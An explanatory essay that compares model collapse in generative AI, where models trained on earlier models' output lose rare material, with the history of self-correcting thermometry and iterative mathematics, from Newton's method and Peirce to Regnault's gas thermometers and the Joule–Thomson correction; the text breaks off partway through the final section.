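# Model collapse and the conditions under which repeated self-correction succeeds or fails

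## Processes that feed on their own results

Model collapse is a fault that develops in generative AI, the kind of program that writes text or makes pictures, when developers train each new program on the output of earlier ones. Rare material drops out first, and the output narrows over repeated rounds. Temperature measurement also relied on its own results for a long time, but it improved. Early experimenters had no thermometer they knew to be correct, so they used thermometers to improve other thermometers, and ended up with more precise and consistent instruments than they started with. A process that feeds on its own results can therefore refine them or ruin them, and the puzzle is what determines which happens.

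Thermometry faced a real circular problem, which Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, described in The HPS Podcast interview *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. To test whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, an experimenter would plot its volume against the real temperature, but finding the real temperature requires a trusted thermometer. A good theory of heat might predict the expansion instead, but nobody can establish such a theory without a thermometer to test it.

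### Iteration when the equation is known

Mathematicians have a well-understood version of this kind of process, which they call iteration: apply a rule to a guess, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. Newton's method is a standard example. It looks for a number at which some function $f$ equals zero, and its rule is

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - \frac{f(x_n)}{f'(x_n)},$$

where $f'$ is the slope of the function. To find the square root of 2, take $f(x) = x^2 - 2$. The rule then simplifies to something a schoolchild can carry out: average the guess $x$ with $2/x$. If $x$ is too small, $2/x$ is too large, so the true root lies between them. Starting from 1, three rounds go like this.

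| Round | Guess $x$ | $2/x$ | Average (the next guess) | Distance from the true root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.333333 | 1.416667 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 1.416667 | 1.411765 | 1.414216 | 0.000002 |

The starting guess hardly matters. From 10, which is a terrible guess, the same rule reaches 1.4142136 in six rounds.

Each round of the calculation uses the number 2 as well as the previous guess, so every new guess depends on the equation $x^2 = 2$. A clerk who copies yesterday's figure into today's ledger, occasionally miscopying a digit, also works from earlier results. But nothing in the clerk's procedure refers to the equation, so an error made on day five is still there on day five hundred, along with later errors.

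In a lecture that Faunce (2023) transcribed in *(Beginning of) The First Rule of Logic, by C. S. Peirce*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce deliberately made an arithmetic error to show how much error a good rule can tolerate. He wanted the cube root of 2, which is 1.2599210 to seven places. The rule builds a column of numbers from any three starting values. Each new entry is three times the sum of the last two entries, plus the entry before those two. Starting from 1, 0, 1, the column continues 4, 15, 58, 223, 858, 3301, 12700. Dividing an entry by the one after it and adding 1 gives a result that approaches the cube root as the column grows, and the last pair gives 1.2599213. Peirce then wrote 16 instead of 15. Every later entry was wrong, and the last was 13381 instead of 12700, but the last pair still gave 1.2599208, about as close as before.

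The effect of the slip faded because the rule itself determines the ratio between entries. If the entries grow by a steady factor $r$, then $r$ must satisfy $r^3 = 3r^2 + 3r + 1$. Adding $r^3$ to both sides gives $2r^3 = (r+1)^3$, so $1 + 1/r$ is exactly the cube root of 2. Peirce concluded much more broadly that reasoning tends to correct itself and "even corrects its premises". The arithmetic shows only that the procedure corrects errors in the results it feeds back, not errors in the rule. If the person computing misremembers the rule and doubles the sum instead of tripling it, the column still settles, but on about 1.353, and further computing won't correct it.

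### Fixed points and contraction

A fixed point is a state that another round of the process leaves unchanged. For the averaging rule it is a number $x$ with $x = (x + 2/x)/2$, which rearranges to $x^2 = 2$. (Writers on thermometry also use "fixed point" for a reproducible event that marks a scale, such as the melting of ice; "reference temperature" is the clearer name for that.)

Having a fixed point is not enough, since the process also has to get there. A contraction is a process in which every round shrinks the distance to the fixed point by at least a certain factor: there is some number $q$ below 1 such that the new distance is at most $q$ times the old one. After $n$ rounds the distance is then at most $q^n$ times what it was at the start, and it goes to zero whatever the start was. A line of algebra shows this for the square root:

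$$x_{n+1} - \sqrt{2} = \frac{(x_n - \sqrt{2})^2}{2x_n}.$$

The right-hand side is never negative when the guess is positive, so after one round the guess is at or above the root. Each later round cuts the distance to the root by more than half, so $q = 1/2$ works. The distance shrinks much faster close to the root, as the table's last column suggests.

Using the equation in every round does not guarantee a contraction. For the function $f(x) = \sqrt[3]{x}$, Newton's method gives $x_{n+1} = -2x_n$, so each round doubles the distance from the answer, 0. The starting point can also matter. The averaging rule converges to $-1.414\ldots$ from any negative guess and fails at 0 because it would divide by zero.

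Convergence is weak evidence of truth. The misremembered version of Peirce's rule also converges, but to 1.353 instead of 1.2599. Someone who saw only the successive results settle would have the same grounds for confidence in either number, because steadiness doesn't show whether the fixed point is the answer the person wanted.

### Epistemic iteration

Chang's solution to the circularity in thermometry was what he called epistemic iteration ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, quotes the definition from Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004), in which people create "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one", to better serve certain epistemic goals. An inquirer provisionally trusts an imperfect standard, uses it to investigate, and then revises the standard based on the findings.

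One of Chang's laboratory cases closely matches the mathematics. Fahrenheit wanted the temperature of a mixture of fluids that started at different temperatures, but the mixing vessel had its own temperature, which shifted the result. The vessel should start at the temperature of the mixture, but that is what the experimenter is trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the two fluids, mixing, taking a reading, bringing the vessel to that reading, and repeating. As an invented example, suppose the vessel accounts for a tenth of the total heat capacity and the fluids alone would settle at 40 degrees. If the vessel starts at 50, the reading is 41. With the vessel at 41, the next reading is 40.1, and the one after that is 40.01. This is a contraction with $q = 1/10$. It works without the experimenter knowing the answer beforehand because each round uses fresh fluids,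 whose starting temperatures determine the correct result.

However, the same thermometer took all of those readings. If its scale is off near 40 degrees, the procedure settles on a wrong number. The parallel with mathematics fails when the scale is in doubt. Anyone who doubts that 1.414216 is close to the square root of 2 can square it and get about 2.000007. There was no such check for temperature. Isaac explains that verifying that temperature varies linearly with the height of the liquid would require some way to know the temperature other than thermometry. *Epistemic Iteration, Validation and Model Evaluation in Astrochemistry*, a conference abstract on computer models of chemistry in space, describes the same problem in a young science. Modellers have no correct solution to compare against, so they can only judge the procedure by its ability to correct itself.

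The philosopher Elgin argues in *Iterative Explication* that an iterative process needs a usable criterion for "better than". Applying the criterion again to the same case should produce the same result, and different people should be able to use it and agree on the outcome. It should also not depend on magnitudes that nobody can detect, which rules out "closer to the real temperature" as a criterion for the early thermometer makers. The goals Chang lists are qualities that scientists already value, such as precision, consistency and scope. Chang and Isaac disagree about whether meeting such goals also brings a measurement nearer the truth.

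Elgin illustrates how a criterion works with the first thermoscopes, which were tubes of liquid without a numbered scale. People disagreed about whether a given breeze was cold, but nearly everyone agreed on plenty of other cases, which investigators could order from colder to warmer. They accepted a thermoscope if its liquid rose and fell roughly in line with those clear cases. They then used it to settle some of the unclear ones, which gave them more clear cases for testing a better device. Elgin calls this pattern a spiral rather than a circle because investigators never test a criterion against the same judgments that they then use it to test.

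Chang distinguishes two kinds of progress this can produce. In enrichment, the later stage keeps what the earlier one affirmed and adds to it. For example, adding a numbered scale to a thermoscope makes it a thermometer, which keeps the order from colder to warmer and also gives amounts. In self-correction, the later stage changes the content of the earlier one. Chang illustrates this with an old experiment in which a person holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into a bucket of lukewarm water. The water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives one reading. People had accepted the thermoscope because its readings mostly matched what they felt, but they came to trust it over their own sensations. Henri Victor Regnault's tests in the 1840s, which compared thermometers with one another, are also self-correction.

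Chang told The HPS Podcast that when iteration goes well, the successive steps converge, and that "convergence means stability", which gives inquirers something to build on without claiming that the end point is absolute truth. Iteration can also reach a dead end, as alchemy did, and inquirers then have to find a new starting point.

In *An historical framework for psychiatric nosology*, the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler (2009) proposed epistemic iteration as a method for revising the classification of mental disorders. He argued that if each revision improves the classification's performance, the process will eventually succeed wherever it began. Even mathematically, this doesn't follow. Guesses at distances 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 from the target improve every time but, if the pattern continues, never get closer than 1. A contraction reduces the distance to the target by at least a fixed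 proportion at every step, which steady improvement doesn't guarantee.

Kendler's own thought experiment better illustrates what could go wrong. It imagines rewinding history ten thousand years and letting it run forward a thousand times. The periodic table would almost certainly take the same form every time. Kendler doubts that major depression or narcissistic personality disorder would, because the present categories owe so much to the opinions of a few influential psychiatrists. In terms of iteration, chemistry has one fixed point that it reaches from every starting position, while psychiatry may have many and reach different ones depending on history.

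### Models trained on models

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, such as every surname that might appear in a parish register. A few surnames are common, but a great many are rare, and these rare outcomes make up the tail of the distribution. A generative model is a program that learns a probability distribution from examples and uses it to produce new ones. Chatbots and image generators are generative models whose outcomes are text and images, and their tails include unusual words, minority dialects and odd compositions.

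Developers have a practical reason to train such models on generated data. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the pool of available training data is steadily shrinking, and generated data help to meet the demand. One round of training a model and producing data from it for the next round is a generation. *Context Collapse* (2026) writes a generation as two steps, fit and sample:

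$$\text{model}_k = \mathcal{A}(\text{Data}^k), \qquad \text{Data}^{k+1} \sim P_{\text{model}_k}.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, which turns a dataset into a model, and the second formula means that the next dataset is a random sample from that model's distribution. Real data, meaning data from the source being modelled, need to appear only once. In the set-up of *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), the first model learns from data drawn from the true distribution, and every later model learns only from its predecessor's output. The equivalent in Newton's method would be to use the number 2 only in the first round.

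Model collapse is the progressive loss of the original distribution over successive generations of training on generated data. The loss starts with the tails.

A parish register shows why rare items disappear first. Suppose a simple model learns the share of each surname from 1,000 entries and writes a new register of 1,000 entries by drawing names at random in those proportions. A surname with a single entry has a chance of $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent, of not appearing in the new register. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. A surname with 100 entries is very unlikely to vanish in the next round, though its share drifts up or down at random. If the process runs long enough, one surname fills the whole register. That state is a fixed point, since the next round reproduces it exactly. Which surname survives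 is largely an accident of sampling. Real generative models can give some probability to things they have never seen, but researchers have produced the same loss of variety in language models as well.

Researchers disagree on what "model collapse" means. *Position* (2025) annotated twenty-eight prominent papers by hand and found at least eight definitions, which were often unstated and sometimes varied within the same paper. Under the strictest definition, collapse is any increase in population risk (the average error on fresh data from the real source) over what training on real data alone would give. By that standard, a model that gets slightly worse in the first generation and then gets no worse has collapsed. Another definition concerns how performance improves with the amount of training data, and collapse is a departure from the pattern that real data produce. Some apparent contradictions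 in the field arise only because papers define the term differently. This report uses it for a loss that continues from generation to generation, not for a small loss that stops.

### Three questions

The same questions apply to thermometry and model training: what is fed back, what comes in from outside, and where the process settles.

The middle question, what comes in from outside, needs the most care. The input may be a constant in a rule, as in Newton's method, or fresh fluids in a vessel, or new real data. It may also be selection alone. An editor who discards half of a model's output before the next round of training adds no examples but still changes where the process goes. The answer can also differ from round to round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* describes loops that mix generated data into the training set "to varying degrees", which are not sealed like the parish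 register's loop.

The questions don't separate people from machines either, since alchemists were people and a pocket calculator can run Newton's method. The natural conjecture is that outside input determines where a process settles, and that a process without any will drift or narrow however carefully each round is done. A closed loop that kept the tails of its distribution through indefinitely many generations would count against this conjecture, as would a loop that lost them despite taking in plenty of good outside data in every round.

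## Regnault's comparison of thermometers, 1840s

In thermometry it isn't obvious what the outside input could have been, since nobody had a true temperature to supply. Chang calls this circularity the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" comes from the Greek word for law), and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, puts it in symbols. An experimenter uses a law $X = f(Y)$ to infer the temperature, $X$, from something visible, $Y$, such as the height of mercury in a tube, but can't test $f$ without already knowing $X$.

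Thermometer makers got round this by assuming the simplest law. They marked the height of the liquid at the freezing point of water as 0 and at the boiling point as 100, then divided the space between evenly. The reading $t$ is then

$$t = 100\,\frac{Y - Y_0}{Y_{100} - Y_0},$$

where $Y_0$ and $Y_{100}$ are the heights at the two marks. This is a straight line through two points. Infinitely many curves pass through the same two points, and the marks give no reason to prefer the line.

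The choice would have been harmless if every liquid had given the same readings in between, but the liquids disagreed.

| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The top and bottom rows agree only because the makers calibrated the thermometers to match at those points. Water does worst because it shrinks slightly as it warms from freezing before it starts to expand. Van Swinden, in *Dissertation sur la comparaison des thermomètres* (1778), complained that the thermometer was the instrument physicists used most widely and perhaps understood least.

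Anyone who thought that a bath of water has one real temperature had to work out which thermometer, if any, gave it. The serious candidates were mercury, alcohol and air thermometers. An experimenter could avoid the question by declaring that each liquid defines its own kind of temperature, or by picking one instrument as the standard.

Even the two marks took a lot of work to establish. According to the 1842 Encyclopaedia Britannica, Robert Boyle proposed using the freezing point of aniseed oil, and Edmond Halley proposed the steady temperature of a deep pit. Boiling water was more convenient, but according to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, the best thermometers in 1776 still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on where it boiled. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to expel the dissolved air.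 The water then reached 112.2 °C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively. Experimenters eventually got a dependable mark by holding the thermometer in steam at a standard pressure instead of dipping it in the water.

### De Luc's mixtures

De Luc also thought it possible to calculate real temperatures without trusting any thermometer. The method of mixtures, which he published in 1772, starts from the two marks. If an experimenter mixes equal amounts of freezing and boiling water in an insulated vessel, the result should lie exactly halfway between them. More generally, $m_1$ parts of water at temperature $T_1$ and $m_2$ parts at $T_2$ should settle at

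$$T = \frac{m_1 T_1 + m_2 T_2}{m_1 + m_2}.$$

An experimenter can produce any temperature between the marks by varying the proportions of the mixture, then put a thermometer in it and see how far off the reading is.

De Luc's scale ran from 0 to 80. At a calculated 40.0, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, an error of 1.4 degrees, its largest. Olive oil read 37.8, saturated salt water 34.9, alcohol 33.7 and plain water 19.2. De Luc wrote of mercury that "certainly nature gave us this mineral" for making thermometers.

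The calculation assumes, however, that water's specific heat, the amount of heat needed to warm a given mass by one degree, is the same at every temperature. If water near boiling needed about 13 per cent less heat per degree than water near freezing, with an even decline in between, the half-and-half mixture would be at 38.6 on De Luc's scale, and the mercury thermometer would be exactly right there. De Luc's result could therefore come from either a slight error in the thermometer or a slight variation in water's specific heat. Measuring the specific heat at different temperatures would settle the question, but that requires a thermometer already known to be accurate.

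Theory was no help either. Many physicists and chemists then took heat to be a material fluid, caloric, and different versions of the idea gave opposite corrections. John Dalton (1808) observed that hot and cold water take up less room once mixed. He reasoned that a smaller volume has less capacity for caloric, so mixtures must be hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy (1803), a French mineralogist, held that at lower temperatures more of the caloric goes into expanding a body and less into warming it, so mixtures must be cooler. Pierre-Simon Laplace (1821) used another version to derive that a gas at constant pressure expands in step with temperature. This would have settled the contest in favour of air, but calculating with the theory required the exact force between two particles of caloric, which nobody knew.

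By 1848 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, considered it demonstrated that specific heats vary. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory*, he concluded that no thermometer could be built on the principle that each degree represents an equal addition of heat.

### Comparability

Henri Victor Regnault, who became professor of physics at the Collège de France in 1841, worked on thermometry as part of a commission from the French government. It wanted the physical data that the theory of steam engines required, including the pressure of steam up to 230 °C.

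Regnault set aside the question of which thermometer gave the real temperature and tested each type for comparability, meaning that thermometers of the same type agree with each other in the same circumstances. An accurate type could hardly lack this property. To test a type, an experimenter builds several examples that differ in some detail, calibrates each one separately at the freezing and boiling points of water, and compares their readings at other temperatures. The mercury thermometers differed in the kind of glass, and the air thermometers, which measure the pressure of air sealed in a bulb, differed in the amount of air inside.

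The mercury thermometers failed. An air thermometer serves here as the common yardstick.

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in ordinary glass | Mercury in Swedish glass | Mercury in green glass | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 149.80 | 150.15 | 150.30 | 150.40 |
| 200 | 199.70 | 200.50 | 200.80 | 201.25 |
| 250 | 250.05 | 251.44 | 251.85 | 253.00 |
| 300 | 301.08 | | | 305.72 |
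| 350 | 354.00 | | | 360.50 |

Glass expands too, so an observer sees only the difference between the mercury's expansion and the glass's, and different glasses expand by different amounts. At 350 °C the two remaining instruments differed by 6.5 degrees. Because both were mercury thermometers, that gap counts against mercury thermometers even if the air thermometer in the first column was wrong. The disagreements were mostly outside the range in which the makers had set the marks. Between 0 and 100 °C they never exceeded 0.30 degrees, according to *Standard Scale of Temperatures*, a chapter from an early twentieth-century textbook on high temperatures.

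Air thermometers agreed with each other much more closely. Regnault compared two, one filled with air at about three quarters the density of the other. When the first read 239.17, the second read 239.21. The largest gap came at the top of the range, where they read 339.68 and 339.39. He then tried air at about double the density, then hydrogen, then carbon dioxide. The differences were around 0.2 degrees, which he put down to experimental error.

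The thermometers agreed even though Regnault had also found that air expands by different amounts at different densities. His memoirs appear in English in *The Expansion of Gases by Heat* (1902), a volume by Dalton, Gay-Lussac and colleagues. Physicists had assumed that all gases expand by the same fraction between the same temperatures and that density makes no difference. Regnault's measurements contradicted both assumptions. Between 0 and 100 °C, the pressure of his thinnest air rose by 36.48 per cent, while that of air 33 times as dense rose by 37.09 per cent. The thermometers could still agree because each was calibrated separately at 0 and 100 °C. Differences in total expansion therefore did not affect the readings, and only differences in how the expansion was spread over the scale could. Thomson reports Regnault's remark that the thermometers would have disagreed much more if he had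 assumed a single rate of expansion for every gas.

One gas, sulphurous acid (sulphur dioxide), gave different readings. A thermometer filled with it read 0.46 degrees below the air thermometer at 137 °C, 1.21 degrees below at 195 °C and 2.95 degrees below at 321 °C. The NYU notes mistakenly call the gas "sulfuric acid". Thomson and the textbook both name sulphurous acid, which Regnault prepared by reacting mercury with sulphuric acid. The gas liquefies easily, and its average rate of pressure increase falls as the temperature rises, so a scale set on the first hundred degrees reads too low at higher temperatures.

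The sulphurous acid thermometer's disagreement with the others makes their agreement with each other more convincing. It worked on the same principle as the air thermometers and had marks at the same two temperatures, so if Regnault's method had somehow been forcing gas thermometers to agree, the method should have made this one agree too. He decided that air thermometers were the only ones he could use with confidence above 100 °C.

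### One assumption instead of a theory of heat

Regnault's test needed only what Chang calls the principle of single value: if temperature is real, a bath of water can't have two temperatures at once. If two thermometers at the same temperature read 360.50 and 354.00, at least one of them is wrong, whatever heat turns out to be. Chang calls this an ontological principle, meaning an assumption about what can count as real. Experience can't establish it, because anyone who got two readings from one bath would blame the instruments before concluding that the water had two temperatures. Chang accepts that such principles could be false.

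Chang uses the term "overdetermination" for determining one quantity in several ways and checking whether the answers match. De Luc's experiment did this, with the formula giving one value for the mixture and the thermometer giving a second. But when the two differed, the fault could lie in the thermometer, in the assumption of constant specific heat, or in the assumption that no heat had been lost. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point that a physics experiment can refute only a group of hypotheses, never one on its own. Regnault kept that group as small as he could by comparing thermometer readings with each other, so he didn't need a theory of how heat behaves in a mixture. Chang calls this "minimalist overdetermination".

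A test with so few assumptions gives a more trustworthy result, but it may be inconclusive. Mercury, alcohol and air thermometers might each have agreed with others of their own type while disagreeing with the other two types, or every type might have failed the test. Regnault could not rule out either outcome in advance, and he was fortunate that air thermometers did well where mercury ones did badly.

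The verdict also depends on what counts as one type of thermometer. A maker who used only ordinary glass could have classed mercury in crystal as a different type, and the 6.5-degree gap would then have counted against neither. The best reply is that air thermometers needed no such narrowing, since their readings still agreed when the density of the air changed and even when some other gases were used. Still, as Granados Mateo points out, an experimenter could always think of another detail to vary, so somebody had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on.

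That judgement depended on how precisely people could measure. In 1888 Chappuis, at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris, published more precise comparisons. Between 0 and 100 °C, a nitrogen thermometer differed from a hydrogen one by about 0.01 degrees and from a carbonic acid one by up to 0.06. These differences were systematic and far too small for Regnault to detect. The bureau responded by narrowing its standard to a constant-volume hydrogen thermometer filled to a stated pressure.

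### Discredited thermometers inside the apparatus

Regnault's air thermometer also seemed circular. Its bulb of air sat in the hot bath, and a thin tube connected the bulb to a column of mercury that measured the pressure. The air in the tube was outside the bath and much cooler. To correct for this difference, Regnault needed the temperature of the air in the tube, which he measured with an ordinary mercury thermometer, the type his own tests had discredited.

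Chang gives several reasons why this was legitimate. There was little air in the tube, and mercury thermometers weren't far wrong at such low temperatures, where they agreed well with air thermometers. The comparison also tested only whether the final readings matched, not how Regnault had obtained them.

In one series of Regnault's gas experiments, the space outside the bulb was about 0.3 per cent of the bulb's volume. With the bulb at 350 °C and the tube at room temperature, an error of one degree in the mercury thermometer's reading of the tube shifts the final result by about 0.014 degrees, roughly one seventieth of the original error. The repeated mixing in Fahrenheit's vessel worked for the same reason, since each round left a tenth of the error.

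Chang's last reason is weaker on its own, because two air thermometers corrected with the same faulty mercury thermometer could share its error and still agree. The argument therefore depends mostly on the correction being small.

In another calculation, Regnault used iteration outright. His formula for the expansion of air at constant pressure had the unknown rate of expansion on both sides. He put an approximate value into one side, worked out the other, and substituted the result back in. This works because the value he put in has only a slight effect on the result.

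### What agreement left open

Regnault's test could not show that the pressure of air rises in proportion to temperature. Suppose that all air thermometers follow some curve $g(T)$, where $T$ is the real temperature, and differ only in a starting pressure $a$ and a scale factor $b$. The pressure is then $p = a + b\,g(T)$, and after the maker has set the two marks the reading is

$$t = 100\,\frac{p(T) - p(0)}{p(100) - p(0)} = 100\,\frac{g(T) - g(0)}{g(100) - g(0)}.$$

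Both $a$ and $b$ cancel, so all these thermometers give the same reading, whatever the curve. The reading equals the real temperature throughout only if $g$ is a straight line.

Suppose $g(T) = T + 0.0005\,T^2$. All the thermometers would read 48.8 at a real temperature of 50 degrees and 391.7 at a real 350. They would pass Regnault's comparability test because they agree with each other. The test can rule out a type of thermometer, but passing it doesn't show that the type is accurate.

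In 1848, Thomson praised Regnault's work as a practical solution but considered the air scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He proposed to define an absolute temperature from the work that heat can do. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, later experiments by Thomson and James Joule established practical agreement between the absolute scale and Regnault's air thermometers.

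### Wedgwood's clay

Regnault's comparisons stopped at about 340 °C, far below the heat of a pottery kiln. The English potter Josiah Wedgwood had already tried to measure kiln heat in the 1780s. In *An Attempt to Make a Thermometer* (1782), he sought a scale from red heat to the strongest fire that clay vessels could stand. His method relied on clay shrinking as it bakes. According to the Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023), he moulded small clay pieces to fit the widest part of a tapering brass gauge. After firing, a piece slid further along the gauge before it stuck, and the engraved scale gave the heat in degrees Wedgwood.

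In *An Attempt to compare and connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784), Wedgwood admitted that his scale was "in a detached state, not connected with any other". He connected it to Fahrenheit's using the expansion of a piece of silver, which overlapped with the mercury thermometer at low temperatures and his clay thermometer at high ones. He calculated that one degree Wedgwood equalled 130 degrees Fahrenheit and that his zero was at about 1077 °F. NYU's notes on the next chapter of Chang's *Inventing Temperature* list the consequences.

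| Melting point | Wedgwood's clay, converted (°F) | Other early methods (°F) | Current value (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 4717 | 1000 to 2233 | about 1763 |
| Copper | 4587 | 1450 to 2548 | about 1984 |
| Gold | 5237 | 1301 to 2590 | about 1948 |

Chang concludes that each rival method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's scale and that the rivals' main strength was their agreement with each other. Some experimenters timed how long a hot object took to cool, which required a law of cooling that nobody had tested at such high temperatures. Others measured how much ice the object melted, which assumed that its specific heat was constant, as De Luc had assumed of water. Platinum pyrometers relied on platinum expanding evenly, and air pyrometers at first had no conclusive argument in their favour, because Regnault's work came later.

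That agreement was loose, as the table shows, but it was enough to expose an error of thousands of degrees. The rival methods depended on different assumptions, so there was no obvious reason why a mistake about cooling would give the same wrong temperature as a mistake about melting ice. Other people also had trouble reproducing Wedgwood's clay pieces, so it was doubtful that the scale met even Regnault's minimum requirement.

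Nobody in these comparisons ever supplied a true temperature. The outside evidence came from the behaviour of glass, mercury, gas and clay, which the experimenters could set up but not control. Regnault could make two mercury thermometers agree at 0 and 100 degrees by marking those points on them, but he could not control their readings at 350, where they differed by 6.5 degrees. Two identical thermometers would have agreed however wrong they were, and the same worry arises when similar language models check one another.

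## Correcting the gas thermometer with its own readings

Regnault's air thermometers agreed with each other, but they could all have shared the same unknown error. Measuring that error required a definition of temperature that didn't depend on air and a way to compare an air thermometer with it. William Thomson supplied the definition. He and James Joule then made the comparison, but they relied on readings from ordinary thermometers.

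### Temperature from an ideal engine

A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot analysed an ideal engine, with no friction and no heat flowing between parts at different temperatures, so that it could run equally well in reverse. He showed that the work it gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies, and not on whether the cylinder holds steam or air. If one produced more work than the other from the same heat, the better engine could drive the other in reverse, return all the heat to the hot body and still have work left over, which is impossible.

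In 1848 Thomson used this result to propose a scale on which a unit of heat descending through any one degree yields the same amount of work. According to NYU, this scale read 53.3 where the air thermometer read 50, and 180.4 where the air thermometer read 200. The difference doesn't count against the air thermometer, because the two scales define a degree differently. Like Carnot, Thomson still assumed that an engine passes on all the heat it receives, just as a waterwheel passes on all its water. By 1851 Joule had convinced him that some of the heat turns into work.

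The definition that lasted came in 1854 from Joule and Thomson, in *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion*. The absolute temperatures of two bodies are in proportion to the heat that an ideal engine takes from one and gives to the other:

$$\frac{T_1}{T_2} = \frac{Q_1}{Q_2}.$$

If an engine takes 1,366 units of heat from boiling water and gives 1,000 to melting ice, the temperature of the boiling water is 1.366 times that of the ice. Setting the difference between them at 100 degrees puts melting ice at about 273 and boiling water at about 373.

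Joule and Thomson adopted this definition because it nearly matched the air scale, measured from the temperature at which the pressure of air would fall to zero. The two scales therefore agree closely partly by choice. But once Joule and Thomson had chosen the definition, the properties of air determined the small differences that remained.

Nobody could read the new scale off an engine, because nobody can build one without friction or make heat flow without a difference in temperature. A thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give the same scale. Such a gas obeys $pv = R\theta$ exactly, where $p$ is its pressure, $v$ its volume, $R$ a constant and $\theta$ the thermometer's reading, and when it expands at a steady temperature it turns all the heat it absorbs into work. In Carnot's engine, the gas expands by some ratio $r$ while it is hot and takes in heat $Q_1 = R\theta_1 \ln r$, then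 contracts by the same ratio while it is cold and gives out $Q_2 = R\theta_2 \ln r$. Therefore $Q_1/Q_2 = \theta_1/\theta_2$, and the thermometer reads absolute temperature. The remaining problem was to find how far real gases depart from ideal behaviour.

### The porous plug

Joule and Thomson pumped air through a long copper coil in a water bath, which brought it to the temperature of the bath, and then forced it through a tightly packed plug of cotton or silk. A thermometer beyond the plug showed whether the air had changed temperature as its pressure dropped. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature as it went in. With the tightest plug, air from a bath at 15.48 °C came out at 14.37 °C on average, after its pressure had fallen from about 79 to 15 pounds per square inch.

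Any change in pressure upset the readings for up to half an hour, so Joule and Thomson ran the pump for at least an hour and a half before recording anything. They found that the cooling was proportional to the drop in pressure, and that carbonic acid (carbon dioxide) cooled several times as much as air. In 1862, a later part of *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion* covered a wider range of temperatures with better apparatus. The table gives the cooling in degrees for a pressure drop of 100 inches of mercury, or about 3.3 atmospheres. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the cooling is inversely proportional to the square of the absolute temperature.

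| Gas | Bath (°C) | Measured cooling | Inverse-square rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 7.1 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Air | 39.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Air | 92.8 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Carbonic acid | 7.4 | 4.37 | 4.4 |
| Carbonic acid | 35.6 | 3.41 | 3.63 |
| Carbonic acid | 54.0 | 2.95 | 3.23 |
| Carbonic acid | 97.5 | 2.14 | 2.52 |

The rule works well for air but overstates the cooling of hot carbonic acid by almost a fifth. Hydrogen instead came out slightly warmer than it went in.

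### From the cooling to the correction

Let $\delta$ be the fall in temperature per unit fall in pressure, $v$ the volume of a unit mass of the gas, $T$ its absolute temperature, and $c$ the heat that warms a unit mass by one degree at constant pressure, expressed as work. Thermodynamics connects them:

$$c\,\delta = T\,\frac{dv}{dT} - v.$$

Here $dv/dT$ is the rate at which the volume grows with temperature at constant pressure. The volume of an ideal gas is exactly proportional to $T$, so the two terms on the right cancel and the gas does not cool. Any cooling therefore measures how far a real gas departs from that proportionality.

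Putting in the inverse-square rule and solving for $v$ gives the volume of the real gas at every temperature. The result is easiest to use in a form that NYU dates to 1887 and credits to the British physicist Hugh Callendar and the French chemist Henry Le Chatelier:

$$pv = RT(1 - \varphi), \qquad \varphi = \frac{c}{3R}\cdot\frac{p\,\delta}{T}.$$

The quantity $\varphi$ is the fraction by which the gas's volume falls short of an ideal gas's volume. For air at the temperature of melting ice, $c/R$ is about 3.5 and the cooling is about 0.275 degrees per atmosphere, so at normal pressure $\varphi$ is about 0.00117, or 0.12 per cent.

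The error in the thermometer's reading is smaller still, because calibrating it at 0 and 100 °C removes most of the shortfall. The formula for an air thermometer at constant pressure gives a reading of 299.80 °C at a true 300 °C, and a reading about 1.2 degrees low at 1000 °C. The comparison that Regnault's test couldn't make therefore supports him, at least over the range he used.

### Why the circle shrinks

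The correction depends on $T$, the quantity the experimenter wants, and on $\delta$, which Joule and Thomson read in degrees of ordinary mercury thermometers. Between 0 and 100 °C, the mercury scale differed by up to 0.30 degrees from the air scale, which was itself being corrected, so the size of a mercury degree could be off by about 1 per cent.

In Callendar and Le Chatelier's procedure, the experimenter first substitutes the air thermometer's own reading for $T$ in the formula, calculates $\varphi$, and uses it to correct the thermometer. The experimenter then puts the corrected readings back into the formula, along with the plug measurements converted to the corrected scale, to get a better $\varphi$. According to Chang, whom NYU quotes, the first substitution is allowable as an approximation because $\varphi$ is so small that the thermometer's reading is roughly equal to $T$.

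An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this works. Suppose the thermometer needs a correction of 0.1 degrees, and its error makes the calculated correction wrong by 1 per cent. Applying that correction leaves an error of 0.001 degrees, a hundredth of the original. If the error in the calculated correction shrinks in proportion, the next correction will be wrong by only 0.01 per cent.

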